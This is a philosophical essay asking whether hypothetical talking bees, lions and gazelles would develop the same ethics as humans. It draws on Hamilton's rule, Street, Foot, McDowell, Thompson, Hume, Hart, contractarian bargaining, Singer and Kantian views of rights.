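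In *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science* (1986), Ruse and Wilson objected to treating ethical premises like mathematical truths, independent of human evolution. In *The Fermi Paradox in Evolutionary Ethics* (2019), Richards attributes to them the view that an alien species could have a radically different morality, and that ours could have been radically different if a few things in our evolutionary past had changed. Richards argues that this is impossible, although he agrees with Darwin that our morality comes from an evolved capacity.

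The disagreement is partly about how much the social instincts can vary and still produce a conscience. The critic John Morley, whom the Darwin Correspondence Project quotes, thought Darwin's bees showed that the foundations of morality lie "in the very conditions of social existence". If he is right, any species with a morality must have some concern for the group. Wilson's termites would meet that requirement, but we would still find their code appalling.

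### Why worker bees destroy each other's eggs

Honeybees are a more useful example than imaginary termites because biologists can explain why honeybee workers came to treat each other's eggs as they do. A writer can give imaginary termites any beliefs.

The explanation starts with a rule that the British biologist William Hamilton published in 1964. An inherited tendency to help relatives can spread if

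*rb* > *c*,

where *c* is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, *b* is the number the relative gains, and *r* is how closely the two are related. Suppose a lioness who defends another's cubs loses half a cub of her own on average and saves two of the other's. If the other is her full sister, *r* is 0.5 and the help is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is more than 0.5. If the other is a first cousin, *r* is 0.125 and the help is worth only 0.25. A tendency to defend sisters' cubs could therefore spread where a tendency to defend cousins' cubs would not.

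Honeybees inherit genes in a different way. A worker can't mate, but she can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A male therefore has only one set of genes, all from his mother. From a worker's point of view, the possible males in the hive are related to her as follows:

- Her own son carries half of her genes, so *r* is 0.5.
- She got half of her genes from the queen, and the queen passes any one gene to half of her sons. The worker's relatedness to the queen's son is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
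- Full sisters get identical genes from their father, because he has only one set to give, so they are related by 0.75. A full sister's son is related to the worker by half of that, or 0.375.
- Half-sisters share only their mother and are related by 0.25, so a half-sister's son is related to her by 0.125.

If the queen mated with only one male, all the workers would be full sisters. A worker would then be more closely related to her sisters' sons (0.375) than to the queen's (0.25), and would have no genetic reason to prefer the queen's eggs. But honeybee queens usually mate with ten or more males. If *n* males father equal shares of the workers, a worker's average relatedness to another worker's son is

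0.125 + 0.25/*n*.

If the workers in a colony have two fathers, a worker's average relatedness to other workers' sons is 0.25, the same as to the queen's sons. With ten fathers, it is 0.15. A worker who destroys another worker's egg, so that the colony raises a son of the queen instead, then replaces a male related to her by 0.15 with one related by 0.25. As long as destroying eggs takes little effort, the tendency to do it can spread, which helps explain why so few workers' eggs survive.

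Now suppose that these bees could talk. In a hive whose queen had mated many times, they might call it wicked for a worker to lay eggs and praise whoever ate them. In a species whose queens mated only once, workers might feel that eating a sister's egg was murder. The two species could build the same combs and visit the same flowers. (Policing can also pay because it keeps workers at their work, so the second species might have some of it too.)

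Each worker would also be tempted to break the rule, because she is more closely related to her own son than to any other male in the hive. She would do best if she laid eggs while everyone else obeyed. A talking worker would therefore have reason to condemn egg-laying in general and hide her own egg, much as a hunter may praise honesty and keep quiet about his own catch. If she has a conscience of Darwin's kind, she may feel guilty about the egg. The bees might in this way arrive at a rule that applies to everyone, a recognisable feature of human morality, and use it to forbid workers from laying eggs, although humans regard having children as a basic right.

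Hamilton's rule explains why a tendency spread, but it does not describe what a bee thinks. A worker bee who could talk might never have heard of relatedness. If she learned about it, she might react like a mother who learns that parental love spread because it helped to spread genes and loves her children no less.

Biologists have also disagreed about how much kinship matters in insect societies. According to the Harvard Gazette (2005), Wilson had come to think that colonies can flourish without close kinship, and that favouring relatives within a colony might disrupt it. If he was right, policing may have spread mostly because it was good for the colony, though this would not change how the bees feel about eggs.

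### New males and small cubs

The American philosopher Sharon Street used lions to make a similar point about considered judgements in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She distinguishes these judgements from "basic evaluative tendencies", which are unreflective feelings that something is called for. A bird may feel some pull towards feeding its chicks without being able to judge that it has a reason to. Street argues that natural selection shaped these tendencies directly and our judgements indirectly, and uses this as a premise in an argument against moral realism.

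Street claims that if our tendencies had been very different, our judgements would have been very different in loosely corresponding ways. She asks us to imagine that we had evolved more like lions. Men would often feel that the situation demanded killing children who were not their own. Women would have no strong tendency to resent a man who killed their children, and would soon be willing to have sex with him. Or we might have evolved like bonobos and felt that sex with all kinds of partners was called for in all kinds of situations, or like social insects and seen our own survival as good only if it was useful to the community.

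Craig Packer reports that a coalition of male lions in the Serengeti stays with a pride for about two years, and that a lioness with living cubs doesn't mate again for about eighteen months. If new males arrive when she has newborn cubs and spare them, their only litter with her will be two or three months old when the next coalition takes over, since pregnancy takes three and a half months. If they kill the cubs, she soon mates again. Their first litter will then be over a year and a half old at the next takeover, and she will be pregnant with a second.

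Assuming that only cubs well under eighteen months old are in danger, the number of litters that the males leave behind with her depends on what the next males do:

| | Next males spare small cubs | Next males kill small cubs |
|---|---|---|
| These males spare small cubs | 1 | 0 |
| These males kill small cubs | 2 | 1 |

Whatever the next males do, killing gains these males one litter. But if every coalition kills, each leaves one litter, exactly as it would if every coalition spared. The males gain nothing overall from the practice, and the lioness loses a litter at each takeover. (Real takeovers are less tidy. Many cubs are older or would have died anyway, so killing gains the males less than this on average.)

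Talking males might notice this and try to agree on a ban on killing cubs. But they would have trouble keeping to it, because a coalition that spares cubs helps males who have already left and can't return the favour. Future males could punish a coalition of killers by killing their small cubs, but the killers would still be left with one litter, the same as if they had obeyed.

### What might lionesses condemn?

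Lionesses have better reason to want a ban on infanticide, and they stay in the pride while the males come and go. They are also less forgiving than Street's description suggests, because although they mate with males that have killed their cubs, they first try to prevent the killing. Anne Pusey and Craig Packer attributed about a quarter of cub deaths in the first year to infanticide, and found that mothers protect their cubs better in groups than alone. When Karen McComb and colleagues played recorded roars to Serengeti lionesses with cubs, the lionesses were alarmed by the roars of strange males but not by those of the cubs' fathers.

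Darwin's theory suggests that a lioness with a better memory could regret mating with the male that killed her cubs, because her willingness to mate is strong but brief, while her attachment to her cubs lasts longer. The male might not regret anything, since he was never attached to the cubs. Guilt about infanticide might therefore appear first in mothers, even though they did nothing to cause it.

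With language, the lionesses could also warn neighbours which males were coming, agree to attack together, or agree not to mate with killers until the dead cubs would have been eighteen months old. If they all kept to the agreement on mating, killing cubs would no longer let males father litters sooner, and males who knew about the agreement would have much less reason to kill.

But refusing to mate puts a lioness's later cubs at greater risk. A lioness who mates early can have cubs more than a year and a half old by the next takeover, while one who waits will have cubs of two or three months, which the next males may kill. Each lioness would like her sisters to keep the agreement while she breaks it. A pride that adopted the policy would therefore need to enforce it, and might come to regard early mating as a worse betrayal than anything the males do. Humans have no close equivalent of this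 rule, but we can easily understand the reasons for it.

Biology would also limit how strict the rule could be. If lionesses refused forever to mate with any male that had killed a cub, they might have no cubs at all, and neither the rule nor the pride would last. Wilson argued more generally that culture can never completely separate from the genes, and gave self-destruction and celibacy as examples of the limits. Both an eighteen-month refusal and having no rule fall within those limits.

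Sons would complicate this further. A lioness's daughters usually stay with her, but her sons leave and may take over another pride, where killing the cubs they find helps them father their own. She might condemn the stranger who killed her cubs but be proud of a son who did the same elsewhere. Once the pride has put its rule into words, though, somebody can ask her what the difference is. She might decide that her son did wrong, or she might say that the rule never covered other prides' cubs, much as many human societies have condemned killing their own members while celebrating the killing of outsiders.

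### From instinct to considered judgement

Street claims less about how inherited tendencies shape considered judgements than her examples may suggest. She presents her evolutionary claims as speculative, and she says that people do not automatically endorse their tendencies, that they can decide to fight them, and that culture can move judgements a long way from instinct. She thinks it likely that humans evolved above all to be flexible in their values, with strong predispositions only on core matters such as survival, reciprocity and the treatment of offspring. If lions were flexible in the same way, infanticide would still be among the subjects their instincts should influence most.

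But human beings have changed their minds about infanticide. Darwin and Cobbe agreed that many societies had practised it for long periods, and today most people think it is terrible. Genetic change is unlikely to explain the shift. Even Wilson, who emphasised the role of genes in behaviour, thought that new and complex behaviour might take hundreds or thousands of generations to evolve, and did not expect human nature to have changed greatly in historical times. If he was right, people with much the same human nature have both accepted infanticide and condemned it.

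Cobbe would have disputed part of this, because she claimed that people who killed infants thought it useful but never considered it a duty. In her view, their moral principles had not been reversed. Her evidence was little more than her impressions of peoples she had read about. Even if she was right about humans, her claim may not apply to bees, since human parents have strong feelings for their babies and bees may have none for drones.

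Street has a good reply to the point about human change. When we reflect, we always judge some of our values by others, because we have no value-free standpoint. People who turned against infanticide could draw on tenderness towards babies, which is also part of human nature. They were using one part of their inheritance to criticise another, rather than reasoning their way out of it.

This seems right, but it makes her argument much less useful for predicting what talking lions would believe. Lions inherit conflicting tendencies too. Lionesses defend their cubs against strange males, and a male who killed cubs when he arrived will later protect his own from the next coalition. A lion who wanted to condemn infanticide could appeal to these protective instincts. We could know the instincts of both sexes and still not know which would prevail after years of discussion, or who would get to speak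 in it. Males are larger, but lionesses usually outnumber them and have known each other all their lives.

*Dehorning the Darwinian Dilemma for Normative Realism* (Deem, 2016) gives another reason to expect a species' judgements to differ somewhat from its instincts. Michael Deem argues that our capacity for evaluative judgement may be a by-product of evolution rather than something that evolved to promote particular behaviour. He also notes that many psychologists distinguish fast, automatic reactions from slow, selective reflection, and that reflective judgements look more like interventions than reflexes. A lioness capable of slow reflection could therefore stop and question an impulse that her ancestors simply followed. She would still need some value to judge it by, and the capacity's origin as a by-product wouldn't give her one.

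Street's inference is therefore strongest where hardly anyone in a species has a motive for objecting. In Darwin's example, the drones would object to the workers' "sacred duty" to kill them, but a worker with no affection for them would have little reason to listen. Wilson's termites might be even harder to persuade that eating the sick and injured is wrong, because the sick and injured themselves want to be eaten. Lions are a much weaker case for her. Killing cubs benefits one group of lions at the expense of another, and the losers already fight back, so lions that could talk would be more likely to argue about infanticide than to agree that it was right.

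## If ethics rests on a form of life, does each species have its own?

Street used lion instincts to predict what talking lions would believe. Philosophers in the tradition of Aristotle think a species' way of life also helps determine which moral beliefs are true for that species. If they are right, humans and talking lions could live by different moral codes without either being mistaken.

### Good wolves and good people

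The British philosopher Philippa Foot set out the best-known recent version in *Natural Goodness* (2001), building on work by her student Michael Thompson. In outline:

1. We understand a living thing by reference to the life of its kind. Wolves hunt in packs, and gazelle calves grow up to graze. These statements are not statistics. Growing up is part of a gazelle's life even though many calves die young.
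2. Some features matter to that life and others don't. A deer needs its speed, but a blue tit can do without the blue patch on its head.
3. An individual that lacks something its kind needs is defective in that respect.
4. Humans are a living kind whose members act on reasons. Someone who ignores reasons that humans need to respond to therefore has a defective will, and Foot thinks this is what vice is.

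One of Foot's examples is a wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't join the hunt. As Levy (2009) explains, this wolf is defective even if it never suffers for its laziness, and so is a honeybee that doesn't dance. A slow deer is defective even on a day when a fast one runs into a trap. Foot says the same of a person who breaks promises and prospers. Humans depend on each other, so they need to be able to rely on each other's word.

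Foot did not say exactly what living well consists of. The philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse was more specific in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999). According to Hendley's *Reassuring Ourselves of the Reality of Ethical Reasons* (2009), Hursthouse judged social animals by how well they are fitted for four ends: their own survival, the continuance of the species, its characteristic pleasures and freedom from pain, and the good functioning of the group.

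### Which virtues would lions share?

The wolf example doesn't fit lions well. Serengeti prides seldom hunt as a team, so a lioness who skips a hunt may let nobody down. Hanging back when strangers approach the territory is a closer parallel, but some lionesses do this regularly and their companions tolerate it. An accurate description of lion life might be that some lionesses lead and others follow late, in which case neither kind is defective. Chrisoula Andreou raises a similar doubt about humans. According to Hendley, she thinks it is reasonable to assume by default that a person of mixed moral character is naturally sound.

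Foot's earlier work suggests a way to decide which human virtues lions would need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) explains that in the 1970s she took a virtue to be a disposition of the will that is generally beneficial and corrects a tendency to go wrong. On that account, a species needs courage if its members have to face danger and are tempted not to. Talking lionesses would need it because they have cubs and territory to defend, and each would rather another went first. A worker bee that attacked intruders without fear would not need courage, because it would have no such temptation to correct. Lions might also need temperance at a carcass, while gazelles, surrounded by grass, would probably need less.

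Any species whose members make plans together would have some use for keeping promises, but it is less certain that it would have a use for justice. Thompson's *Three Degrees of Natural Goodness* compares practical reason, the capacity to act on reasons, with eyesight. Failing to tell two colours apart is a defect in some species and not in others. Likewise, one reasoning species might think only about how to get what it wants. Another might also consider its own future, and a third might treat a promise or an injury to somebody else as a reason in itself.

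Foot argues that humans belong to the last kind, but Thompson points out that nothing in her theory requires every reasoning species to belong to it. He calls her "a substantive Hobbesian about other possible forms of life", after Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who tried to base morality on self-preservation. Foot's theory therefore supports convergence of content only as far as different species need the same things.

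### McDowell's rational wolf

The philosopher John McDowell objected that the needs of a species can't settle what a reasoning member of it should do. He made the argument in "Two Sorts of Naturalism" (1995), which came out before *Natural Goodness* but was aimed at the position that Foot went on to develop there. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Wolves need to cooperate in order to hunt well. An ordinary wolf joins the hunt without considering whether to.
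2. Suppose a wolf acquires reason. It can now imagine doing things that don't come naturally to wolves, such as lying in the shade until the others have killed something.
3. It can therefore ask why it should join the hunt.
4. The answer "wolves need to cooperate" is true of wolves in general, but it doesn't follow that this wolf needs to cooperate today. (Humans have thirty-two teeth, but you may not.) The others might well succeed without it.
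5. Even if the wolf did need to cooperate, it could ask how much weight to give that need when it decides what to do.
6. So facts about wolves are now something for it to consider, and they no longer decide the matter.

McDowell concludes that once a species acquires reason, its nature "abdicates from a previously unquestionable authority" over the individual. On his view, the wolf might still decide to hunt after thinking it over, and do so with more conviction than before.

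The argument works against ugly instincts as well as useful ones. A talking male lion could not justify killing cubs by saying that male lions do this, because he could have asked himself whether to go on doing it. McDowell therefore gives some support to the idea that reflection would lead different species toward similar ethics, since any reasoning animal could question its inherited instincts. But he doesn't claim that they would all reach the same answers.

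### Reasons, and what makes them reasons

Foot's later book contains a reply, which Hlobil and Nieswandt develop in detail in *Foot without Achilles’ Heel*. They distinguish an agent's reason for doing something from the explanation of why it is a reason. Suppose the wolf told the pack last night that it would wait at the ford, and the others are counting on it. Its reason to go is that they are counting on it. This is a good reason for a wolf because wolves need to rely on each other, but the wolf doesn't have to care about wolves in general or about being a good one.

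Hlobil and Nieswandt compare this with logic. Someone who knows that the zebra are either at the river or on the hill, and learns that they aren't at the river, may conclude that they are on the hill. She doesn't have to prove first that this form of argument is valid. If she did, she would also have to prove that her proof was valid, and so on without end, so she could never draw the conclusion.

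Suppose the wolf agrees that it has a conclusive reason to go to the ford, but still asks why it should. As Voorhoeve (2009) explains in *The Grammar of Goodness*, Foot holds that acting on moral reasons is part of practical rationality, so she thinks the wolf can be given no further reason to do what is rational.

This seems right but incomplete. McDowell's wolf could ask a better question, which is whether the others' reliance on it is a reason at all. Foot's defenders can then ask what the wolf is comparing that reliance with. If it accepts without argument that saving effort is a reason to lie in the shade, but wants a special justification for keeping its word, it has assumed that self-interest is the real standard. Foot came to think this assumption was a mistake. She was impressed by Warren Quinn's argument that if rationality only meant satisfying one's preferences, it would require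 a person with cruel preferences to be efficiently cruel.

Hursthouse concedes more to McDowell. She accepts that humans have no single way of life in the sense that wolves do, and says that our characteristic way of living is to do what we can rightly see reason to do. That would presumably be true of talking wolves too, so they could reform the pack without ceasing to be good wolves. But this view makes the appeal to a species' nature less informative, because we would have to know what talking wolves have reason to do before we could say what a good one is like.

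In the more ambitious form of the reply, standards of reasoning depend on the species. The needs of wolves would help determine what counts as good reasoning for a wolf, and lions might correctly reason differently. Kantians would deny this, because they think the basic standards are the same for all rational beings.

McDowell thinks that people learn to see moral reasons through a good upbringing. Cadilha (2019) explains in *An Unrealistic Account of Moral Reasons* that, for McDowell, these reasons exist whether or not anyone notices them, but people can examine their ethical outlook only from within. Cadilha objects that someone with the wrong upbringing might then need something like a conversion, because no argument could lead her from her present concerns to the reasons she has missed. The difficulty would be worse between species, because a lion raised among lions and a human raised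 among humans might each criticise their own ethics carefully and still have no argument that would move the other.

### Could a lion wrong a gazelle?

Even if two species accepted the same moral principles, they might not be able to wrong each other. Thompson, in *What is it to Wrong Someone?*, distinguishes doing wrong from wronging somebody. Someone who shoots a legally protected bird breaks the law but does not legally wrong the bird. But if killing a woman called Sylvia would provide organs to save five other people, you would still owe it to her not to do it, and she would have a right against you that you not kill her. Thompson thinks your duty and her right are a single relation, which each of you can recognise from your own side.

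Thompson argues that such a relation can exist only if both parties fall under the same order of justice, and that two orders can be exactly alike and still be distinct. His example is a pair of peoples on opposite sides of the Alps, the Lombards and the "Schlombards", who by coincidence have the same language and the same law of contract. A man from each side meets the other in the mountains, and they go through the usual songs and handshakes. Each believes he has made a contract, but there isn't one, because each people's law binds only its own members to one another. Thompson says the two peoples have "different principles with exactly the same content".

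Talking lions and gazelles might be in the same position. Suppose both species say that it wrongs an innocent creature to kill it. By the usual test, their principles have converged completely. But when a lion kills a gazelle, he might only be breaking a lion rule about gazelles, as the hunter broke a human rule about birds. Whether he also wrongs her depends on what can bring two parties under one order of justice. Thompson considers three answers:

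- **A shared practice.** This is the answer of David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher. It explains easily how both parties come to have the same concept, since both learned it from the practice. But it implies that people who share no practice with us can't be wronged by us, and Thompson finds that intolerable even when the outsiders are human.
- **A shared form of life.** This is the answer of Aristotle and, he thinks, of Foot. It covers all humans, including strangers with no customs in common. It leaves out Martians, and would leave out gazelles if the killer is a lion.
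- **Reason itself.** This is Kant's answer, and it would cover every talking species. But species whose capacity to reason arose separately would then need some common source for their idea of justice. Thompson thinks Kant could supply one only by treating reason as a single law at work throughout nature, which is a lot to believe.

Thompson presents the difficulty as a puzzle and doesn't choose between these answers. On the Aristotelian view, lions and gazelles would have separate concepts of justice even if their moral textbooks agreed word for word. A lion who spared the first talking gazelle he met could therefore be kind to her but not just. Thompson adds that different species could later develop a shared practice that might bind them to each other, and that other virtues might protect strangers in the meantime.

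The match between lions and gazelles might not be an accident like the one in the Alps. If both species arrived at the same rule because they had to live with companions they couldn't always watch, that would explain the match. Thompson could answer that similar causes need not produce a shared concept. Two countries may each invent money because barter is inconvenient, but a shopkeeper in one can still refuse the other's coins.

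That answer is more convincing for contracts than for killing. A contract depends on a ceremony having a particular effect, so it matters whose ceremony it is. But if a gazelle says to a lion, "You are wronging me," and he would say the same in her place, it is hard to believe he has misunderstood her.

### What if cruelty suits the species?

A common objection to Foot's theory is that it would justify a cruel code if the code suited a species. Any description of how male lions live includes killing small cubs after taking over a pride, so a male who spares them looks defective, much like the wolf that won't hunt. If lions could reason, the theory might seem to imply that a good male has reason to kill cubs and that mercy in him is a vice.

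Foot has a good answer to this version of the objection. She distinguished how a feature evolved from its function in the lives of a species' present members, and denied that the human good is just survival and reproduction. She said that being unable to have children is a defect in a human, but that choosing not to have them need not be a defective choice. Reasoning lions could likewise have goods besides leaving descendants. Hursthouse's four ends also count against the killing, because it harms the lionesses and gains the males nothing once every coalition does it. The practice may therefore benefit each new coalition without being good for lions in general.

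The four ends may not rule out every cruel arrangement, however. According to Moral Apologetics' *John Hare’s God’s Command, Section 4.4.2, “Good Roots and Good Wolves”*, they give us no way to say why some dispositions to pursue them are good and others are not. A pride might function smoothly because the others were terrified of one lioness. Hursthouse would find it even harder to exclude cruelty to outsiders, since all four ends concern the animal itself, its species or its group. If talking lions let their cubs practise on live gazelles, the cubs might become better hunters and enjoy themselves, and no lion would be worse off.

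Foot's defenders could say that no species capable of reasoning would live like this. Thompson leaves room for that reply, because he isn't sure that the idea of a reasoning species with no place for justice makes sense. But humans can reason and have still been very cruel to outsiders, so relying on that reply would be risky.

The alternative is to accept that a cruel code could be right for some species, but deny that accepting this means approving of the code. A healthy mosquito is a good mosquito, but nobody has to be glad that it is healthy. Humans who met the cruel lions would still have human reasons to rescue the gazelles, and could fight the lions if necessary. But they could not say that the lions were reasoning badly. Many people will think we should be able to say this, and for them the reply gives up too much.

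Thompson's interpretation of Foot makes this drawback especially clear. He says that at a certain level our confidence in justice has to be groundless, because treating justice as a reason is part of what makes humans the kind of animal they are. A species without justice could be equally confident in its own way of reasoning, for the same reason. Its existence would not show that humans were wrong to care about justice, but humans would have no neutral argument that the other species was wrong not to care.

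## Would talking lions owe anything to talking gazelles?

Suppose lions and gazelles both talk, and each species has a complete ethics of its own. The lions keep their promises to each other and condemn a lioness who leaves her sisters to face intruders. The gazelles condemn false alarms and protect one another's calves. But neither species has a rule against harming the other, whether a lion kills a gazelle or a gazelle tricks a lion cub into the path of a buffalo herd.

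The two codes are alike, but the lack of a rule between the species suits lions much better, because they lose very little by it while gazelles lose their lives. Gazelles therefore have a much stronger reason to want such a rule, though they are far less able to get one.

### Hume's weaker creatures

In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume argued that the rules of justice exist only because they are useful. If nature gave everyone more than they could want, nobody would bother to divide things into mine and yours. If people cared about each other's interests as much as their own, they would not need promises. Justice is useful only between these extremes, where goods are limited and people are partial to themselves but can learn to act more fairly.

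Hume then imagined a species that lives among humans and can reason, but is so weak in body and mind that it could never resist us or make us feel its resentment. He thought the laws of humanity would bind us to give these creatures "gentle usage", but that we would not, strictly speaking, owe them justice. Society, he said, "supposes a degree of equality", so they could have no rights or property against us, and only our compassion would protect them.

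Hume argued that humans would owe gentle usage, but not justice, to rational creatures too weak to resist us. On his view, language alone would not bring gazelles under the protection of justice. They would also need some way to punish lions for killing them. Gentle usage could hardly include being eaten, but it depends on compassion, and lions might feel none for gazelles.

Talking gazelles might not be as helpless as Hume's creatures, though. Gilbert Harman, in *Una defensa del relativismo moral* (2015), the Spanish edition of an essay from 1975, points out that slaves can organise and threaten to revolt, while animals cannot. Language would bring gazelles somewhat closer to the slaves' position. They could tell each other where every lion in the area was, so that most hunts failed. They could all leave the territory of a pride that took too many calves, or tell the hyenas where the lionesses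 had hidden their cubs.

Hume noticed that the strong can misjudge how weak others are. He wrote that Europeans' superiority over American Indians had tempted them to imagine that they stood to Indians as humans stand to animals, and to throw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. He also thought that women had usually won a share of men's rights, although men were strong enough to keep them down. Lions might similarly discover that they had underestimated gazelles.

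But a gazelle's right not to be eaten should not depend on how much trouble she can cause. Hume says justice would be useless between such unequal parties because the powerful suffer no inconvenience from using their power. But justice would be extremely useful to the weak. Hume judges justice by the good of the public, so his argument works only if the public excludes the weaker creatures, and they would surely dispute that exclusion.

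### Armour on one side

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) imagined people who had impenetrable shells, like giant land crabs, and could extract their food from the air. Rules against violence and theft would then lose the special status they have for us. As things are, Hart thought, a legal system without such rules would have no point in having any others, at least among people who want to survive close to one another. He called the need for these rules a "natural necessity".

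H. L. A. Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961) lists five natural facts behind these rules. People are vulnerable to attack. They are roughly equal, in that nobody can dominate the rest for long without help, and even the strongest must sleep. They have limited altruism, limited resources, and limited understanding and strength of will.

All five would probably hold among talking lions, and most of them among talking gazelles. But approximate equality fails between the two species. Lions sleep for most of the day, and a gazelle that found one asleep could do it very little harm. If neither species could hurt the other, neither would need a rule against violence. But lions can hurt gazelles and are effectively safe from them, so gazelles badly need a rule that lions can do without.

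Hart said that a legal system could meet his minimum and still deny a large slave population any protection from violence and theft, as real societies had done. A system would fall below that minimum only if its rules protected nobody, not even the slave owners. Sherwin (1986), in *Opening Hart's Concept of Law*, objects that Hart's natural facts therefore fail to secure any minimum moral content. This is a fair criticism if we want those facts to guarantee decent laws, but they still help to predict that lions would forbid killing within the pride and see no need to forbid it elsewhere.

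Harman's theory of morality leads to much the same prediction. He holds that morality comes from a tacit bargain between people of unequal power, and uses this to explain why most of us think it is worse to harm people than to fail to help them. Both the strong and the weak gain when everyone refrains from harm, but a strict duty to help would fall mostly on the strong. Lions would not gain even from a ban on harming gazelles, because they would lose their food.

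### A treaty between the pride and the herd

Lions might still gain from a more limited bargain. Suppose that a pride kills five gazelles a year from a herd of fifty. Hunting them costs the pride 3 units of effort, and watching for lions and fleeing from them costs the herd 4. The herd offers to hand over five animals a year instead, which it will choose from the old and the sick. The lions would eat about as well as before and the herd would lose the same number of members, but together they would save up to 7 units. (They would save less if the herd had to guard the chosen animals, who might well try to run.)

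Both groups do better, but some gazelles do much worse. Suppose that forty of the fifty are healthy and ten are old or sick. Lions already catch weak animals more easily, so the risks might look like this:

| | Hunting | Handing over the old and sick | Equal lottery | Weighted lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk for each healthy gazelle | 5% | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| Yearly risk for each old or sick gazelle | 30% | 50% | 10% | 30% |
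| Deaths per year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Effort the herd spends avoiding lions | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the herd shares the saved effort equally, each gazelle saves 4/50, or 0.08 units. An old gazelle gets this in exchange for an extra 20% chance of death. She gains only if her life is worth less to her than 0.4 units, a tenth of what the herd now spends each year on avoiding lions. The healthy gazelles are safer and also save effort, and they outnumber the others four to one.

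Whether contractarianism supports the treaty depends on who has to agree to it. If the herd bargains as a single party, handing over the old and sick is an excellent deal. If every gazelle has to agree, the old and sick will refuse. The healthy will probably refuse an equal lottery, because it doubles their risk. But everyone could accept a weighted lottery that leaves each gazelle's risk unchanged, since they would all save effort and nobody would be in more danger. So a contractarian can object that the original treaty would leave some gazelles worse off than having no treaty.

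But the healthy gazelles may not need the others' consent. They could push an old or lame gazelle towards the lions, and she could do nothing to make them regret it. She is as powerless against her own herd as Hume's weaker creatures are against us. If morality is based on mutual advantage, it is hard to justify protecting anybody whose cooperation isn't worth having, and such individuals exist within a species as well as outside it.

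A contractarian might answer that the healthy will be old one day. A young gazelle could reasonably accept more danger later in return for less danger now, and if every gazelle went through both stages, the treaty might not be unfair to anyone. This is a good answer for gazelles who grow old under the treaty, but not for one who was already old when the treaty began or has been lame since birth. She bears the extra risk without having had the safer years that were meant to make up for it.

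The chosen gazelles may also be unable to agree to the treaty. Harman, following Hobbes, says a person can't sincerely intend now to let others kill her later, because she knows she would ignore the intention when the time came. He defines an agreement as a set of shared intentions, not a ceremony. By that definition, a gazelle who voted for the treaty drops out of it when the herd chooses her, and the others are then using force against her.

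Suppose a drought leaves only one pool, where the lions can easily catch any gazelle. The treaty no longer saves the pride any effort, so mutual advantage gives the lions no reason to spare healthy gazelles, unless they expect to need the treaty again after the rains. The treaty was only a truce if they break it now. But if they keep it because they promised, or because the gazelles trusted them, they have begun to treat what they owe the gazelles as a reason in itself.

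Hume's theory allows either outcome. He thought that war suspends justice, and that the laws of war are rules designed to benefit people at war. The treaty could be such a rule. But he also thought that justice spreads from the family to the larger society, and then between societies as they deal with each other for mutual advantage. Lions who had kept the treaty for generations might come to see the herd as a partner. Even so, they would owe the herd only what the treaty promised, and they would keep eating its lame members without guilt.

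Gauthier would not let the lions use what they now take by force as their starting point for bargaining. But without the threat of hunting, the gazelles would have no reason to hand over any of their own, and the lions would have no reason to accept his rule. Contractarianism explains well how the two species might stop fighting, but it does much less to explain why the lions should care about a gazelle who has nothing to offer them.

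### Can the lions' reasons stop at the pride?

Other philosophers think that a being who gives reasons has to care about such gazelles, whether or not there is anything to gain from them. Peter Singer (1981), in *The Expanding Circle*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Members of a group have to justify their conduct to one another.
2. "It benefits me" will not satisfy the others, so a justification has to be disinterested, meaning that it doesn't depend on who is giving it.
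3. Anyone who reasons in this way can come to see that her own interests are one set among many, and no more important than similar interests of others.
4. Nothing in this reasoning applies only to members of the group. An ethical decision should therefore give equal weight to the interests of everyone it affects.

The Prindle Institute (2016) illustrates the early steps with apples. If I claim that I may steal your apples but you may not steal mine, the group will ask why I am special, and "because I am me" is not an answer. The same kind of question then arises about why my tribe should be treated differently from other people. Singer calls reasoning "inherently expansionist". He expects the standards of rational, social beings to tend towards impartiality even in a remote galaxy, though he allows that other forces might restrain this tendency much more than in humans.

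Singer's argument is weakest where it moves from the group to everyone. "Lions may eat gazelles" is already disinterested in one sense, because a lioness can defend it to the pride without mentioning herself, and every lion can accept it. Singer replies to rival principles by asking what supports them. If people defend a rule because it is good for everyone, then everyone's interests are what matter. If they merely like the rule, their preference counts for no more than anyone else's. If they say the rule is simply true, Singer thinks they are appealing to a mysterious moral reality that we don't need.

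The lions could choose the first of these options and say that "everyone" means every lion. Singer would ask why it should mean that, and talking gazelles would certainly ask too. It is a good question, but the lions do not obviously contradict themselves if they decline to answer it. They would be treating species membership as a basic consideration, much as Singer treats interests. To show that they are mistaken, he needs the claim that similar interests matter equally whoever has them, and the lions have not yet accepted it.

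Harman agrees that there is some pressure toward Singer's view, because people try to make their attitudes coherent and it is arbitrary to condemn cruelty to humans but not to animals. But people also tend to keep their existing attitudes and to satisfy their desires, which he thinks explains why human concern for animals is weak and wavering. If he is right, talking lions might take the gazelles' question seriously and still answer it badly, since they want meat much more than most humans do.

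Singer's principle would not necessarily condemn the treaty, either. He suggests deciding impartially by imagining that we live the lives of everyone affected, one after another, and asking which set of lives we would prefer. The treaty causes no more deaths than hunting does, and old gazelles have fewer years left to lose. Somebody who had to live all fifty lives might prefer the handover to hunting. Impartial concern would include the lame gazelle's interests, but other gazelles' interests could still outweigh them.

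Kantians would object to the handover more directly. Kant denied that a man who shoots his old dog fails in a duty to it, because "the dog cannot judge" (quoted in Levine's *Korsgaard on animals and ethics*). A talking gazelle can judge, since she can ask the lion what entitles him to kill her and tell whether his answer is any good. On a Kantian view, rights protect the freedom of beings who can choose their own way of life. Korsgaard explains in *A Kantian Case for Animal Rights* that Kant ties this freedom to reflection rather than intelligence, so talking gazelles could have such rights even if they were less clever than lions.

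In the next step of the Kantian argument, the lion considers his own case. If somebody tried to kill him for food, he would demand a justification, and he would think his ability to live by his own choices entitled him to one. The gazelle has the same ability, so the lion owes her a justification too.

Kantians also disagree with contractarians about why the species should make an agreement. Korsgaard notes that Hobbes and Locke thought people leave the state of nature out of prudence, while Kant thought morality requires them to. On Kant's view, lions and gazelles who could not avoid each other would have a duty to set up laws protecting each of them. The treaty would not satisfy that duty, because it sacrifices some gazelles for the convenience of the rest.

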